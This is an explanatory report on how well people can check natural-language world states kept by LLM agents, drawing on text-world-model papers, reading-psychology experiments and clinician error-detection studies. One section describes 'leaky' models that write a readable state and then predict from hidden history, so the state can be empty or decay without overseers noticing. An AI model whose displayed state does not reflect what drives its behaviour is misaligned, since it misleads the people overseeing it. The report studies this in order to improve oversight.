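# Can people check long world states written in natural language, and what does it cost?

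## What a written world state is and what checking one involves

A world model predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from theories of human mental models in cognitive science, through the "frames" that Minsky proposed in the 1970s, to the neural networks of Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent can learn entirely inside a simulation generated by its own model. Many such systems store the state of the environment as a long row of numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

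Large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI that reads and writes text) can describe an environment in a textual world state, which is a written account of what is true there at a given moment. An AI system keeps or produces this account and updates it as events come in. People call it interpretable mainly because they can open it and read it. Checking it is harder than reading it, because the checker has to find what is false, missing, outdated or too vague to test. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from related tasks, such as checking clinical records or AI-written drafts. How far that evidence applies depends on what a world state contains and how it goes wrong.

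### From one state to the next

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text world models, put a transition function at the centre of their definition. The function takes the state at step t and a candidate action, and returns a text that describes the state at step t + 1:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

(The hat marks a prediction.) If the state contains "The fridge is closed" and the action is "open the fridge", the next state should contain "The fridge is open" and keep every other fact the same, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In general, the next state must preserve every fact the action didn't affect and update every fact it did, including those about things nobody mentioned.

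An agent rarely sees its whole environment, so it has to infer the state from what it has observed and done. The result is a belief state, a summary of past observations that stands in for the full history. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) writes the exact version as b = P(s | h), the probability of each possible state s given the history h. The paper uses the example of a car about to change lanes. A forecast of a smooth lane change is of little use if nobody has checked the blind spot, and a good belief state would record that the blind spot is unchecked. Among the agents the paper reviews that keep their state as text, Statler, StateAct and ABBEL hold a single running estimate, while Agent-BRACE also records how uncertain the estimate is.

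A written world state describes what is true at one step, which distinguishes it from rules and memories that may look similar. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one LLM writes theories of how a game works, such as what happens when water meets a carrot seed, and another uses them to predict the next state. Those theories are rules, which apply at every step. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator called Trace2Env that separates three kinds of text. A "worldbook" describes how the environment behaves, the state describes what is currently true, and a memory records what happened before. A checker needs the same separation, because a sentence that is right as memory ("the onion was raw when the player came in") can be wrong as part of the state.

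### Three ways to write a state down

Li and colleagues sort text world models by the form in which they express the state. For example, a text adventure might contain an open fridge with cheese inside. Free prose could describe this as "The fridge is open and there's some cheese in it." A structured record would have two entries, open(fridge) and in(cheese, fridge). Executable code would have two assignments, fridge.open = True and fridge.contents = ["cheese"], and a program could apply the next action to them directly.

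Prose comes easily to an LLM and has room for anything that words can express. What it gives up is constraint. The medium does nothing to stop a writer from contradicting an earlier sentence or leaving a fact out, and Li and colleagues name consistency and completeness among the things that it only weakly enforces. ("Some cheese" is already a little vague, too.)

A structured record follows a schema that gives each entity and relation a set place, which makes the record easier to track and verify. However, it leaves out anything the schema has no slot for. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a schema for a cooking game. The schema has separate entries for fried, roasted and grilled food but none for when a fact became true, which someone looking for outdated entries would want to know.

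Code is the most exact option, since running it twice gives the same successor state, but it needs a world with exact rules. Li and colleagues' chart of existing systems has no entry for executable code that models the social world, such as a user's changing preferences during a conversation. Code also limits checking to people who can read it.

### A kitchen with four faults

Suppose an agent plays a text adventure where it must make a meal of fried onion and cheese. The log of the game so far has four entries. This log is the source, meaning the observations, records or ground truth that someone checks a state against.

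| Step | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The player enters the kitchen and sees a stove, a closed fridge, and a counter with a cookbook and a raw red onion on it. The only exit leads west. |
| 2 | The player takes the red onion. |
| 3 | The player opens the fridge. There is a block of cheese inside. |
| 4 | The player fries the red onion on the stove. |

After step 4, the agent's written state reads:

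1. The player is in the kitchen.
2. There is a stove in the kitchen.
3. A cookbook is on the counter.
4. The fridge is open.
5. The player is carrying the red onion.
6. The red onion is raw.
7. The only exit leads east.
8. The meal is nearly ready.

Each line is a statement, the smallest part of a state that can be true or false by itself. The first five are correct. The exit in line 7 is a commission error, a statement that is false or that the source doesn't support. To catch it, a checker looks up exits in the log and finds "west" at step 1. If the log didn't mention an exit, the checker would have to read all of it before calling the line unsupported. Finding a contradiction therefore takes less work than confirming that a statement is unsupported, and the difference grows with the length of the log.

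The statement in line 6 that the red onion is raw is stale, meaning that it was true earlier but the agent didn't update it when the world changed. Stale statements can pass a check because earlier entries in the source support them. A checker who looks up "The red onion is raw" in the log will find a raw red onion at step 1 and, if the search stops there, will pass the line. The right check is to find the latest entry that bears on the onion, here step 4, and compare its date with the date of the statement.

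Even the latest relevant entry may not show the change. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt on a computer terminal, which prints nothing informative in reply. The first output to show that the file is gone is the error message when someone tries to open it, perhaps many turns later. Until then, a checker who reads only the observations would have no reason to question a statement that report.txt exists. To see that the statement is false, the checker also needs the list of actions and enough knowledge of terminals to infer that the file is gone.

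The next fault is an omission. The state leaves out the cheese in the fridge, which the log records at step 3 and which is needed for the meal. Nothing in the eight lines reveals this, so the checker has to start from the source instead of the state and decide, for each fact, whether the state includes it and whether it should. Whether a fact should be included depends on the task. The colour of the fridge, for example, could be left out even if the log mentioned it, because it doesn't affect the meal. Without an agreed task, two careful checkers could disagree about what is missing and both be right.

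None of the three procedures can check line 8, because "nearly ready" is ambiguous. The onion is fried and the cheese is still in the fridge, so the meal is nearly ready if the phrase means that no cooking remains, but not if it means that the ingredients are out and only need combining. The log contains every relevant fact, but those facts don't determine which meaning is intended. Someone has to settle the meaning, by asking whoever designed the state or by adopting a rule, before the line can be compared with the source.

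### When a fact is absent

How a reader should interpret the missing cheese depends on whether the list is assumed to be complete. Database theorists call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything not on the list is false, whereas under the open-world assumption it is unknown.

The same eight lines mean different things under the two conventions. Under the closed reading, the state implies that there is no cheese in the kitchen. That is false, so the omission has the same effect as a commission error, and an agent that relied on the state might look for cheese elsewhere. Under the open reading, the state doesn't settle whether there is cheese, and a sensible agent looks in the fridge. A checker who doesn't know which convention applies can't tell how serious the omission is, or in some cases whether it is a fault at all.

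Current systems differ on what a missing entry means, even within text games and terminals. Long and colleagues make their episode state deliberately incomplete, and Trace2Env treats a missing entry as unknown. The prompt that Gao and colleagues give their model also permits an incomplete state and asks only for facts the model is confident about. In the belief interface of Kumar and colleagues, however, a missing entry can mean that a possibility has been ruled out. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent can ask where an object is and get a list of every cupboard, drawer or other container with a probability above zero, so the system has ruled out any container not on the list. A reader who interpreted missing entries the same way in all of these systems would misread at least one of them.

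A state can also mix the conventions explicitly. "The fridge contains cheese and nothing else" claims to list everything in the fridge but leaves open what else is in the kitchen. Such sentences are useful to a checker because an omission makes them false, and the checker can catch that by comparing them with the source.

### The claim that text makes states inspectable

The people who build these systems often give readability as a reason for using text. Li and colleagues contrast text world models with models that predict pixels or numerical codes, saying that text "can be read, edited, verified" and passed back to an agent. Gao and colleagues call textual states "directly inspectable" and list interpretability as one of their four advantages. Levy and colleagues describe their system's output as human-interpretable theories.

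The same claim appears in statistical work on time series. A state-space model, of which the hidden Markov model is the best-known kind, infers a hidden state from observations. It combines a transition model for how the state changes at each step with an emission model for how the state produces observations. *State-Space Modeling in Natural Language* uses an LLM for both and makes the hidden state a concise description in words, partly because numerical states are often not interpretable. The observations can be large bodies of unstructured text. The paper's preliminary experiments model the course of a disease from clinical notes and relations between countries from news articles.

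In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) also call numerical states unintelligible, but their agent still plans with them. A second component, Somniloquy, learns to translate the plans into English. To train it, they wrote a program that narrates the true events of a simulation and used its sentences as the target translations. Because the English only describes the numerical state, a wrong sentence may come from an error in the state or in the translation, and a reader of the English can't tell which.

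These papers also use "interpretable" with different readers in mind. Kumar and colleagues propose an interpretable interface for another LLM, which questions the world model while deciding what to do. Being able to understand each sentence of a state is also a much weaker property than being able to find one that is out of date. A reader can understand "The red onion is raw" without knowing whether the onion has since been cooked.

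### States that a model writes and then ignores

Another problem with the claim is that a system may write a state and show it to everyone, but base its predictions on something else. Gao and colleagues show that this can happen and build a system that prevents it.

They compare three designs. A stateless model predicts the next observation straight from the full history and the action. A "leaky" model first writes a state, then predicts from the state and the history together. Their own design, which they call strict mediation, splits the work into steps and cuts off the history after the first:

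- Encoding: the model reads the history and writes the current state.
- Transition: it reads that state and the action, and writes the next state.
- Decoding: it reads the next state and the action, and writes the observation that the player would see.

One LLM performs all three steps, with a different prompt for each. The prompts for the second and third steps leave out the history, so those steps can't use anything the encoder didn't write down.

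A leaky model can predict well with a worthless state. Its encoder can write the same string, such as "All is well", at every step, whatever happens. Its decoder can ignore that string and predict from the history, which it can still see. With enough capacity, the model's predictions are as good as possible, even though the mutual information between state and history (a measure of how much one reveals about the other) is exactly zero.

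That trick fails under strict mediation. If the state is always the same string, the decoder's output can depend only on the action, and it will be wrong wherever the past matters. More generally, if the encoder writes the same state for two histories that call for different predictions, the decoder can't get both right. Perfect prediction therefore requires a state that keeps everything in the history that helps predict the next observation, a property called sufficiency. (The argument applies most directly when the model always writes the same state for the same history, as it did in the evaluation. A model that wrote states at random could write down a guess about the future and match the true odds on average without having recorded them.) For imperfect models, the information about the next observation that the state has lost is at most the average prediction error, with both measured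 in the same units.

Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than truth. A sufficient state contains what the decoder needs to predict the next observation, in whatever form the decoder has learned to use. It could also contain false statements that the decoder ignores, and it could omit facts that don't affect the next observation. In the kitchen, a state without the cheese would be sufficient for predicting what happens when the player walks out of the door.

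To train the strict model, Gao and colleagues had it write several candidate states for each history, several next states for each candidate, and several observations for each next state. They rewarded the branches whose final observation matched the real one. They gave smaller rewards to states that supported the predicted observation, avoided duplicates, and contained facts whose removal made the prediction worse. Each training step took 1.58 times as much computing as it did for the leaky model.

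The researchers tested the designs in TextWorld, a text adventure generator that they used to make cooking games, and ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. Both games run on an engine that tracks every fact exactly, so the researchers could score the written states as well as the predictions. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's facts that are on the list of correct ones) and recall (the share of the correct facts that the model included) into a number between 0 and 1. For example, the kitchen state has seven statements, not counting the vague line. Five of them are right, and the state should contain eight facts, so precision is 5/7, recall is 5/8, and F1 is 0.67.

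The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three LLMs used. The hardest cases are those where describing the next observation takes the most facts, at least 4 in TextWorld and at least 30 in ScienceWorld. The remaining rows come from rollouts, in which the model predicts several steps ahead without seeing new observations.

| Test | Observation F1, leaky | Observation F1, strict | State F1, leaky | State F1, strict |
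|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, hardest cases | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, hardest cases | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |
| TextWorld, one step ahead | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.312 | 0.331 |
| TextWorld, nine steps ahead | 0.497 | 0.601 | 0.142 | 0.247 |
| ScienceWorld, one step ahead | 0.728 | 0.822 | 0.557 | 0.598 |
| ScienceWorld, nine steps ahead | 0.694 | 0.798 | 0.263 | 0.501 |

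In the first row, the two designs predict almost equally well, but their states differ by about a tenth of a point. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the leaky version predicted slightly better than the strict one on the same TextWorld cases (0.633 against 0.614) but wrote worse states (0.271 against 0.329). The ScienceWorld rollouts are more worrying. Between one step and nine, the leaky model's state score fell by more than half while its predictions hardly changed, so someone monitoring only the predictions would have missed the decline in the written state.

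Strict mediation helps, but its states still score low. The paper's reported 98% improvement is a rise from 0.106 to 0.210, for Qwen3-4B nine steps ahead in TextWorld. Even the best TextWorld result has a state F1 of only 0.531, against an observation F1 of 0.706. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. The list of correct facts includes only those needed to describe the next observation, so a true fact about another room lowers precision. A state F1 of 0.531 therefore does not mean that nearly half the statements were false. Some of the gap probably also comes from the decoder, which has learned how these games usually go and can fill in what the state lacks.

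Gao and colleagues print two example states that show the quality better than the averages do. The player has spent a while in a bathroom and has just walked into a corridor. The leaky model's state contains a stale statement that still places the player in the bathroom, and the model then predicts a view of the bathroom. The strict model's state correctly places the player in the corridor, and the model predicts a corridor. But that state also contains the entry fried(cookbook), although the history printed beside it mentions no cookbook. A human reader would spot that error quickly. It is much less clear whether the same reader would notice a wrong compass direction two entries later, and the experiment didn't test this, because no person judged the states. They were JSON lists of predicates from a fixed vocabulary, and a program compared them with the simulator's facts. Free prose would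 have left far more room for vagueness, and the comparison would have needed a judge.

### What has to be in place before a check is worth making

Checking a written state reveals something about the system only if the system depends on that state. Gao and colleagues' design guarantees this dependence, but other designs don't. Trace2Env gives its world-model agent both the current state and the memory of earlier turns, which makes it leaky in Gao and colleagues' sense. A false line in the state might do no harm because the agent consults the memory, and a correct line might go unused. Agents may also fail to use good information even when they have it. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Qian and others (2026) in which LLM agents with access to a perfectly accurate simulator often failed to consult it, misused its answers, or did worse when the researchers forced them to use it.

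To test whether a system depends on a statement, a checker can delete or change the statement and see whether the system's predictions or actions change. Gao and colleagues did a version of this during training, removing facts one at a time and measuring how much worse the decoded observation became. They warn that removing a fact may have no effect in such a test even if the fact matters for a later action, so a null result on one step doesn't prove that the system ignores the fact.

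A checker needs a source to compare the state against. In a text game, the engine provides a perfect one. Outside games, the source is usually a log of observations, and as the deleted file shows, a log can be accurate in every line and still not show what changed. Checking is harder still for the systems in *State-Space Modeling in Natural Language*, where the state describes a patient's illness or the relations between two countries. The only source available is the notes or articles from which the model inferred the state. A checker can test whether the description of an illness fits the notes, but the notes may not be enough to tell whether it fits the patient.

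In practice, the requirement that a state be checkable conflicts with the requirement that the model use it. A checker needs a source to compare the state with, and the natural choice is the full history. But if the model can also read that history, it can bypass its written state. Strict mediation removes the history from the prediction steps, but Gao and colleagues concede that the encoder writes the state in one go and later steps can't recover whatever it misses. To meet both requirements, a designer would have to store the history where the checker can read it and the predictor can't.

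## Laboratory studies of how readers miss contradictions and outdated facts

A checker who has both the log and the state still has to read them, and much of that work is holding one sentence in mind while judging whether another agrees with it. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1970s. In a typical planted-error study, researchers insert a contradiction or a false detail into a short text and count how many readers notice. The texts are about subjects like the Black Death or Noah's Ark, but the mental work is similar to checking a written world state.

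### How readers picture a situation

Someone who reads "The player fries the red onion on the stove" soon forgets the exact wording but keeps a mental picture of a kitchen with a player, a stove and an onion that is no longer raw. Psychologists call this picture a situation model. It covers who is present, where things are, what the characters want and what has happened so far. Readers also fill it out with general knowledge that the text leaves out, such as the fact that the stove is hot. When the text reports a change, readers tend to slow down and revise the model, but they revise some parts better than others. In ordinary stories, they often lose track of where things are unless they have been asked to pay attention to locations.

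A reader can keep only a few ideas active at once. In the psychologist Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model, each new sentence first calls up a loose set of related ideas. The ideas with the most connections to one another stay active and the rest fade. A faded statement can become active again if a later sentence shares a concept with it. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) interpret their results using a refinement of the model that adds a quick, passive check of each new idea.

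That check can only compare the new sentence with what is active at the time. If "The red onion is raw" has faded and nothing in the new sentence revives it, the reader can't notice that a sentence about the fried onion contradicts it. Many readers miss the contradiction even when both statements are active.

### Contradictions in neighbouring sentences

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each. Two of the three ended in a pair of adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. The researchers made the contradictions easier to find than in ordinary reading by telling the students to look for them, explaining two examples beforehand, setting no time limit and leaving the whole text in view.

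Glenberg and colleagues had half the students read a single paragraph and the other half read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. They also varied the grammar of the last sentence. For example, a text on currency devaluation first said that foreign demand for American goods had increased. One version of the last sentence referred to "this limited foreign demand", as if the reader already knew about it. The other introduced the limited demand as a new conclusion, at the end of a sentence about inventories and delivery times. The researchers expected readers to look for a match when the wording pointed back to something, and to add a new conclusion to their understanding of the text without looking for one.

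The table shows how often students missed the contradiction, with 47 students in each row. The last column counts only those who missed it and rated their understanding of the text 3 or 4 on a 4-point scale.

| Length of text | Contradicting fact presented as | Missed | Missed, with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already known | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | new | 32% | 15% |
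| Three paragraphs | already known | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | new | 62% | 51% |

In the last row, 24 of the 29 students who missed the contradiction were confident that they had understood the text. Glenberg and colleagues' explanation is that readers assume they understand until they notice a problem, so a contradiction they miss gives them no reason for doubt. If that's right, a checker's feeling that a state is consistent is weak evidence that it is.

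The contradictory sentences were adjacent in every condition, so the extra misses in the longer texts came from the amount of text before them. Students also reported contradictions in consistent texts more often when the texts were longer (30% versus 17%), though longer texts gave them more sentences to misjudge.

World states are probably closer to the rows with new information. A line like "The red onion is raw" states a fact about the onion without referring back to an earlier line. But it is much shorter and plainer than a sentence about devaluation, which should make a contradiction easier to see.

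The grammatical result needs some care, because other work points in the opposite direction. Bohan's *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007) describes experiments in which Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to report false statements about common facts. People found 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses, which present their content as background. *Validating presupposed versus focused text information* (Singer, Solar and Spear, 2017) also raises the possibility that readers fail to check what a sentence takes for granted. The difference may be that "this limited foreign demand" sends the reader back to a particular sentence, whereas a passing detail in a subordinate clause doesn't.

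### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981) first demonstrated this illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants gave the expected answer to 52.3% of such questions, although they knew the facts and had been warned that some questions might be faulty. When they judged statements as true or false instead, they missed the error in 26.5% of them. The substitute has to resemble the right name, and the illusion disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses".

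The finding has held up well since. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates twenty years of experiments in English, French and Dutch, with miss rates from about 9% to 52%. Speckmann and Unkelbach then ran four experiments with 914 people in total, using multiple-choice questions that always offered "can't say" or a similar option. In the first two, participants missed the error in 49% and 53% of the faulty questions.

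Lack of knowledge and lack of effort explain little of this. In their second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach later asked participants for the right names and excluded the questions each participant didn't know the answer to. The illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%. In the third, some participants gained or lost 30 cents per answer and could earn up to €12. They fell for an average of 8.1 of 20 faulty questions, 16% fewer than the 9.6 for participants without the incentive.

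Barton and Sanford (1993) showed that noticing a wrong word depends heavily on whether it suits the scene. They asked people, without warning them, where to bury the survivors of an air crash. According to Büttner's table, 60% noticed the problem with "survivors", but only 17.5% did when the question said "injured", "wounded" or "maimed". Only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead". In another experiment, people noticed the error 26% of the time when one version of the question was about a plane crash, and 80% of the time when the same version was about a bicycle crash. Bohan infers from such results that readers may give only cursory attention to a word that fits the overall scenario.

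This matters for LLM-written text, because its errors are likely to suit the scene. Gao and colleagues' model wrote the entry fried(cookbook), a Nixon error that stands out at once. An exit that leads east instead of west is a Moses error. The entry still gives a direction where one belongs, so a reader may miss the error even after reading the correct direction in the log.

### What happens when a reader misses a contradiction

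Readers may react to a contradiction without reporting it. In their first experiment, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit found that people read a sentence more slowly when it was inconsistent with the text before it. In the second, they asked people to judge whether such sentences were consistent, and people missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, they turned the sentences into explicit questions, and people were about as accurate on inconsistent items as on consistent ones. Readers apparently remembered the relevant facts but failed to use them when judging the sentences.

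In Bohan's eye-tracking experiments, people read short stories with a wrong word in them. In one, a hijacked jet lands and the authorities negotiate with the hostages instead of the hijackers. When readers missed the wrong word, their eye movements looked much as they did on text without errors. This doesn't fit neatly with how Singer and colleagues interpret the slowdown in their first experiment, which they take as a sign of detection below the level of awareness. The slowdown may have come mostly from people who did notice.

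In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later recall them. Many missed the contradiction, and those people often recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results in Kintsch's model by assuming that such readers believe too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they already thought.

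Readers can explain away a conflict especially easily when the text describes a changing world. In a story, "the onion is raw" followed by "the onion is fried" means that someone cooked it. A world state describes a single moment, so the same two lines contradict each other, but a checker who reads the state like a story will assume that someone cooked the onion and miss the contradiction.

### Facts that used to be true

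A stale statement poses a further problem, because the reader may correctly remember that it was true. *Revising what readers know*, by Rapp and Kendeou, describes experiments by O'Brien and colleagues (1998) on outdated descriptions. A story might present Mary as a vegetarian, say later that she has given this up, and then have her order a cheeseburger and fries. Readers still had difficulty with the order, even though it fit what they now knew about her, because the old description had stayed in memory and the cheeseburger reminded them of it.

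Here the outdated fact interfered with reading a correct sentence. In a world state, an outdated fact could lead readers to wrongly flag a line that the system has correctly updated. It could also make a stale line seem right because it feels familiar.

Outdated facts also continue to shape people's reasoning after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers could recall the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less often when the messages offered another cause, such as arson. A correction that only removes a fact leaves a gap in the reader's situation model, and readers tend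 to fill it with the old fact.

None of these readers were asked to find outdated lines, so the experiments explain why a reader might miss one but don't measure how often that happens. Bohan describes a study by Sturt and colleagues (2004) that is closer to reading successive versions of a world state. People read a short passage twice and were asked to report any word that had changed. They were less likely to notice when "cider" became "beer" than when it became "drink", and more likely to notice either change when the sentence had emphasized the cider. Many updates to a world state are also small changes to details that nobody has emphasized.

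### What a warning changes

Researchers often didn't warn readers about errors, and people may detect more when they know that errors are present. In two of Bohan's experiments that used the same faulty stories, readers he had warned detected 49.7% of the faults, compared with 39% for unwarned readers. The real difference may be larger, because the unwarned readers reported afterwards whether they had noticed each fault, with the wrong word printed in bold, and some probably claimed to have noticed more than they had.

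Instructions also affect how many faults people miss. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997), whose results Bohan also reports, found that people missed 18.3% of faulty questions when told to be accurate and 32.9% when told to be both accurate and fast. Kamas and colleagues (1996) compared people who only looked for faults with people who also had to answer the questions. Büttner's table gives detection rates of 62% for the first group and 40% for the second. However, the first group also rejected more sound questions. Kamas and colleagues concluded that this group had become more willing to call a question faulty, but no better at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

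Drawing attention to the incorrect word seems to help more than a general warning. Brédart and Modolo (1988) had people judge sentences in French. People missed 9% of the wrong names when the sentence focused on the name ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and 34% when it focused on something else. A checker usually can't benefit from this, because someone would already have to know where the error was to draw attention to it.

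These rates don't apply directly to someone checking a world state. The readers were mostly students with little at stake, though the small effect of money suggests the low stakes matter less than one might expect. The texts were only a few sentences or paragraphs long, and errors were common. Half the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were faulty, whereas a state may contain one error in hundreds of lines, and rare errors are generally harder to catch. The Moses questions also relied on facts most readers already knew.

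### One onion in two places

Suppose the kitchen state has grown to several dozen statements, including "The red onion is in the fridge" and "The player is carrying the red onion". These can't both be true.

If the two lines are adjacent, the first is still active in memory when the reader reaches the second, and both name the onion. The closest measurements are Glenberg and colleagues' miss rates of 11% to 62%. The lower end seems more likely here, because the sentences are short and readers need only everyday knowledge to see the conflict. Some readers would still miss it, perhaps because they picture the player taking the onion out of the fridge.

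If the two lines are forty statements apart, the reader has probably begun to forget the first by the time they reach the second. The words "red onion" may bring it back to mind, but they may equally bring back other lines about the onion, and "the vegetable" would be an even weaker reminder. Theory therefore predicts that readers will miss more contradictions but be just as confident. None of the experiments above measured detection at that distance. The closest evidence comes from two unpublished studies that Glenberg and colleagues summarise, in which a passage late in a 1,600-word text contradicted something that readers could infer from earlier parts. In the first study, 92% of 24 readers were confident that they understood the late passage. In the second, 95% were, and in interviews no reader reported noticing the contradiction. But the researchers hadn't asked them to look for one,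 and many weren't confident that they had understood the earlier passages. A checker looking for errors in simple statements should do better.

If both lines use the word "onion", a checker can also search the state for it and view the lines together, which makes the distant case like the adjacent one. But readers who miss a contradiction usually feel that they have understood the text, so a checker who searches only when something seems wrong would rarely search for the onion. Searching for every object in the state would be safer, but it would take longer as the state grows.

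## Experiments in which people look for errors in AI-written records

In the laboratory studies, people checked texts that psychologists had written for the experiments. No published study appears to have measured how well people find errors in an AI agent's world state, belief state or memory. In two papers, people read such records for other reasons and had some trouble with them.

An agent with a memory stores text about past events and retrieves some of it when a question comes in. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), annotators looked at 200 questions, each with the right answer, the system's answer and every memory the system had retrieved. They agreed with an LLM judge on whether the system's answer was right in 184 of the 200 cases (92%). Agreement fell to 85% on why a system had failed. Most of the confusion was over whether the system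 had failed to retrieve the right information or had retrieved it and not used it. This was often unclear even to people who could see all the retrieved memories, which suggests it is hard to tell from the text alone whether an agent relies on its written state.

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses records that are closer to a belief state. LLMs and a human annotator wrote down what the speakers in recorded dialogues believed. An LLM judge then compared each record with a reference version and listed contradictions, omissions, unsupported beliefs and false beliefs. The researchers checked the judge's findings for one dialogue by hand and upheld 155 of 177 about the record written by the model o3-mini, but only 98 of 187 about the human-written record. This tested the judge, so it doesn't measure what share of errors people find. It does show that a list of alleged errors in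 a belief record also needs to be checked.

### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

The closest thing to a controlled test is a study that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, in which they planted errors in AI-generated replies to patient messages. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each one 18 messages from fictitious patients. Every message came with an AI-generated reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarise the study.

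Four of the 18 drafts were faulty. One misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed the error in about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 left the error in, at least four per draft must have edited something else and still sent the error. Anyone using a log of edits to measure checking would therefore overestimate how much took place.

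In a survey after the task, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. Yet all but one physician had sent at least one faulty message, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Glenberg and colleagues' students were similarly confident despite missing contradictions. However, 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so a physician who rated the typical draft had reason to rate it highly.

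The vaccination guidance is the only clear case of a stale statement in this group of studies. A patient's question is unlikely to contain the current guidance, so the physicians had to recall it. At most seven of the 20 physicians corrected the outdated statement. A checker with an up-to-date log could look for the newer fact there.

### Clinicians with the source beside them

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied errors an LLM had made on its own. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 LLM-written summaries of doctor-patient conversations or hospital stays. They read the source and the summary, highlighted any important source sentence missing from the summary, and then edited the summary. In about half of the reviews, software marked likely errors for them. The results below come from the 38 reviews without that help.

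Unaided, the three clinicians highlighted an average of 50.4% of the omissions, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. Three people are too few to tell which of them is typical.

The average review had 33 highlighted sentences, and only 15.2% of the highlights matched a true omission. Source documents in the two collections average 52 and 115 sentences, so given the mix in this study, a typical source had roughly 90. A person who highlighted 33 of 90 sentences at random would find more than a third of the omissions on average. This estimate is rough because the averages describe the whole collections, but it makes the 50.4% of omissions that reviewers found much less impressive.

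Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the answer key. GPT-5 decided which source sentences counted as omissions, using a human-written summary of the same document to judge what mattered. Those human summaries have gaps too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to audit 45 clinician-written notes from ACI-Bench, the collection of doctor–patient conversations that Bedi and colleagues drew on. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 7.1. If the human summary left out a fact, GPT-5 may have treated the fact as unimportant, and a clinician who rightly highlighted it would have lost a point.

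The clinicians also removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinations, meaning summary sentences that the source didn't support (commission errors, in the terms used here). That figure may overstate how many they noticed. One clinician reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch, and a rewrite can remove a false sentence without the writer noticing that it was false.

### Radiologists and the MEDEC physicians

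Fox and colleagues also collected published figures on how well people detect errors in clinical text. In one of these studies, by Shen and colleagues (2026), 12 radiologists looked for omissions and found between 42% and 92% of them, with an average of 61.8%. These omissions were missing words that a reader could notice from the text itself, as in "The player is carrying the red". The missing cheese in the kitchen example leaves no such gap, so people would probably find far fewer omissions of that sort.

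MEDEC, a set of clinical texts by Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), tests only for commission errors. Each text is either correct or has exactly one detail replaced with a wrong one, and readers have no source to compare it with. Fox and colleagues report that two physicians who judged whether each text contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time.

Those percentages measure accuracy across faulty and sound texts together, so they don't separate missed errors from false alarms, a difference that matters to anyone hiring a checker. If half of the texts are faulty, a cautious reader who catches 40% of the faulty texts and never flags a sound one is right 70% of the time, and so is a suspicious reader who catches 90% but wrongly flags half of the sound texts.

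### Why the rates don't line up

The figures in the table have too little in common to rank, so they don't show that radiologists are better checkers than primary care physicians.

| Readers | What they checked | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | Short replies to patients, 4 of 18 with a planted error | Physicians who corrected a given error | 25% to 35% |
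| 3 clinicians | LLM summaries, with the source open | Omissions highlighted | 50.4% |
| The same 3 clinicians | The same summaries | Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% |
| 12 radiologists | Text with words missing | Omissions found | 42% to 92% |
| 2 physicians | Clinical texts with one false detail or none, no source | Texts classified correctly | 69% and 81% |

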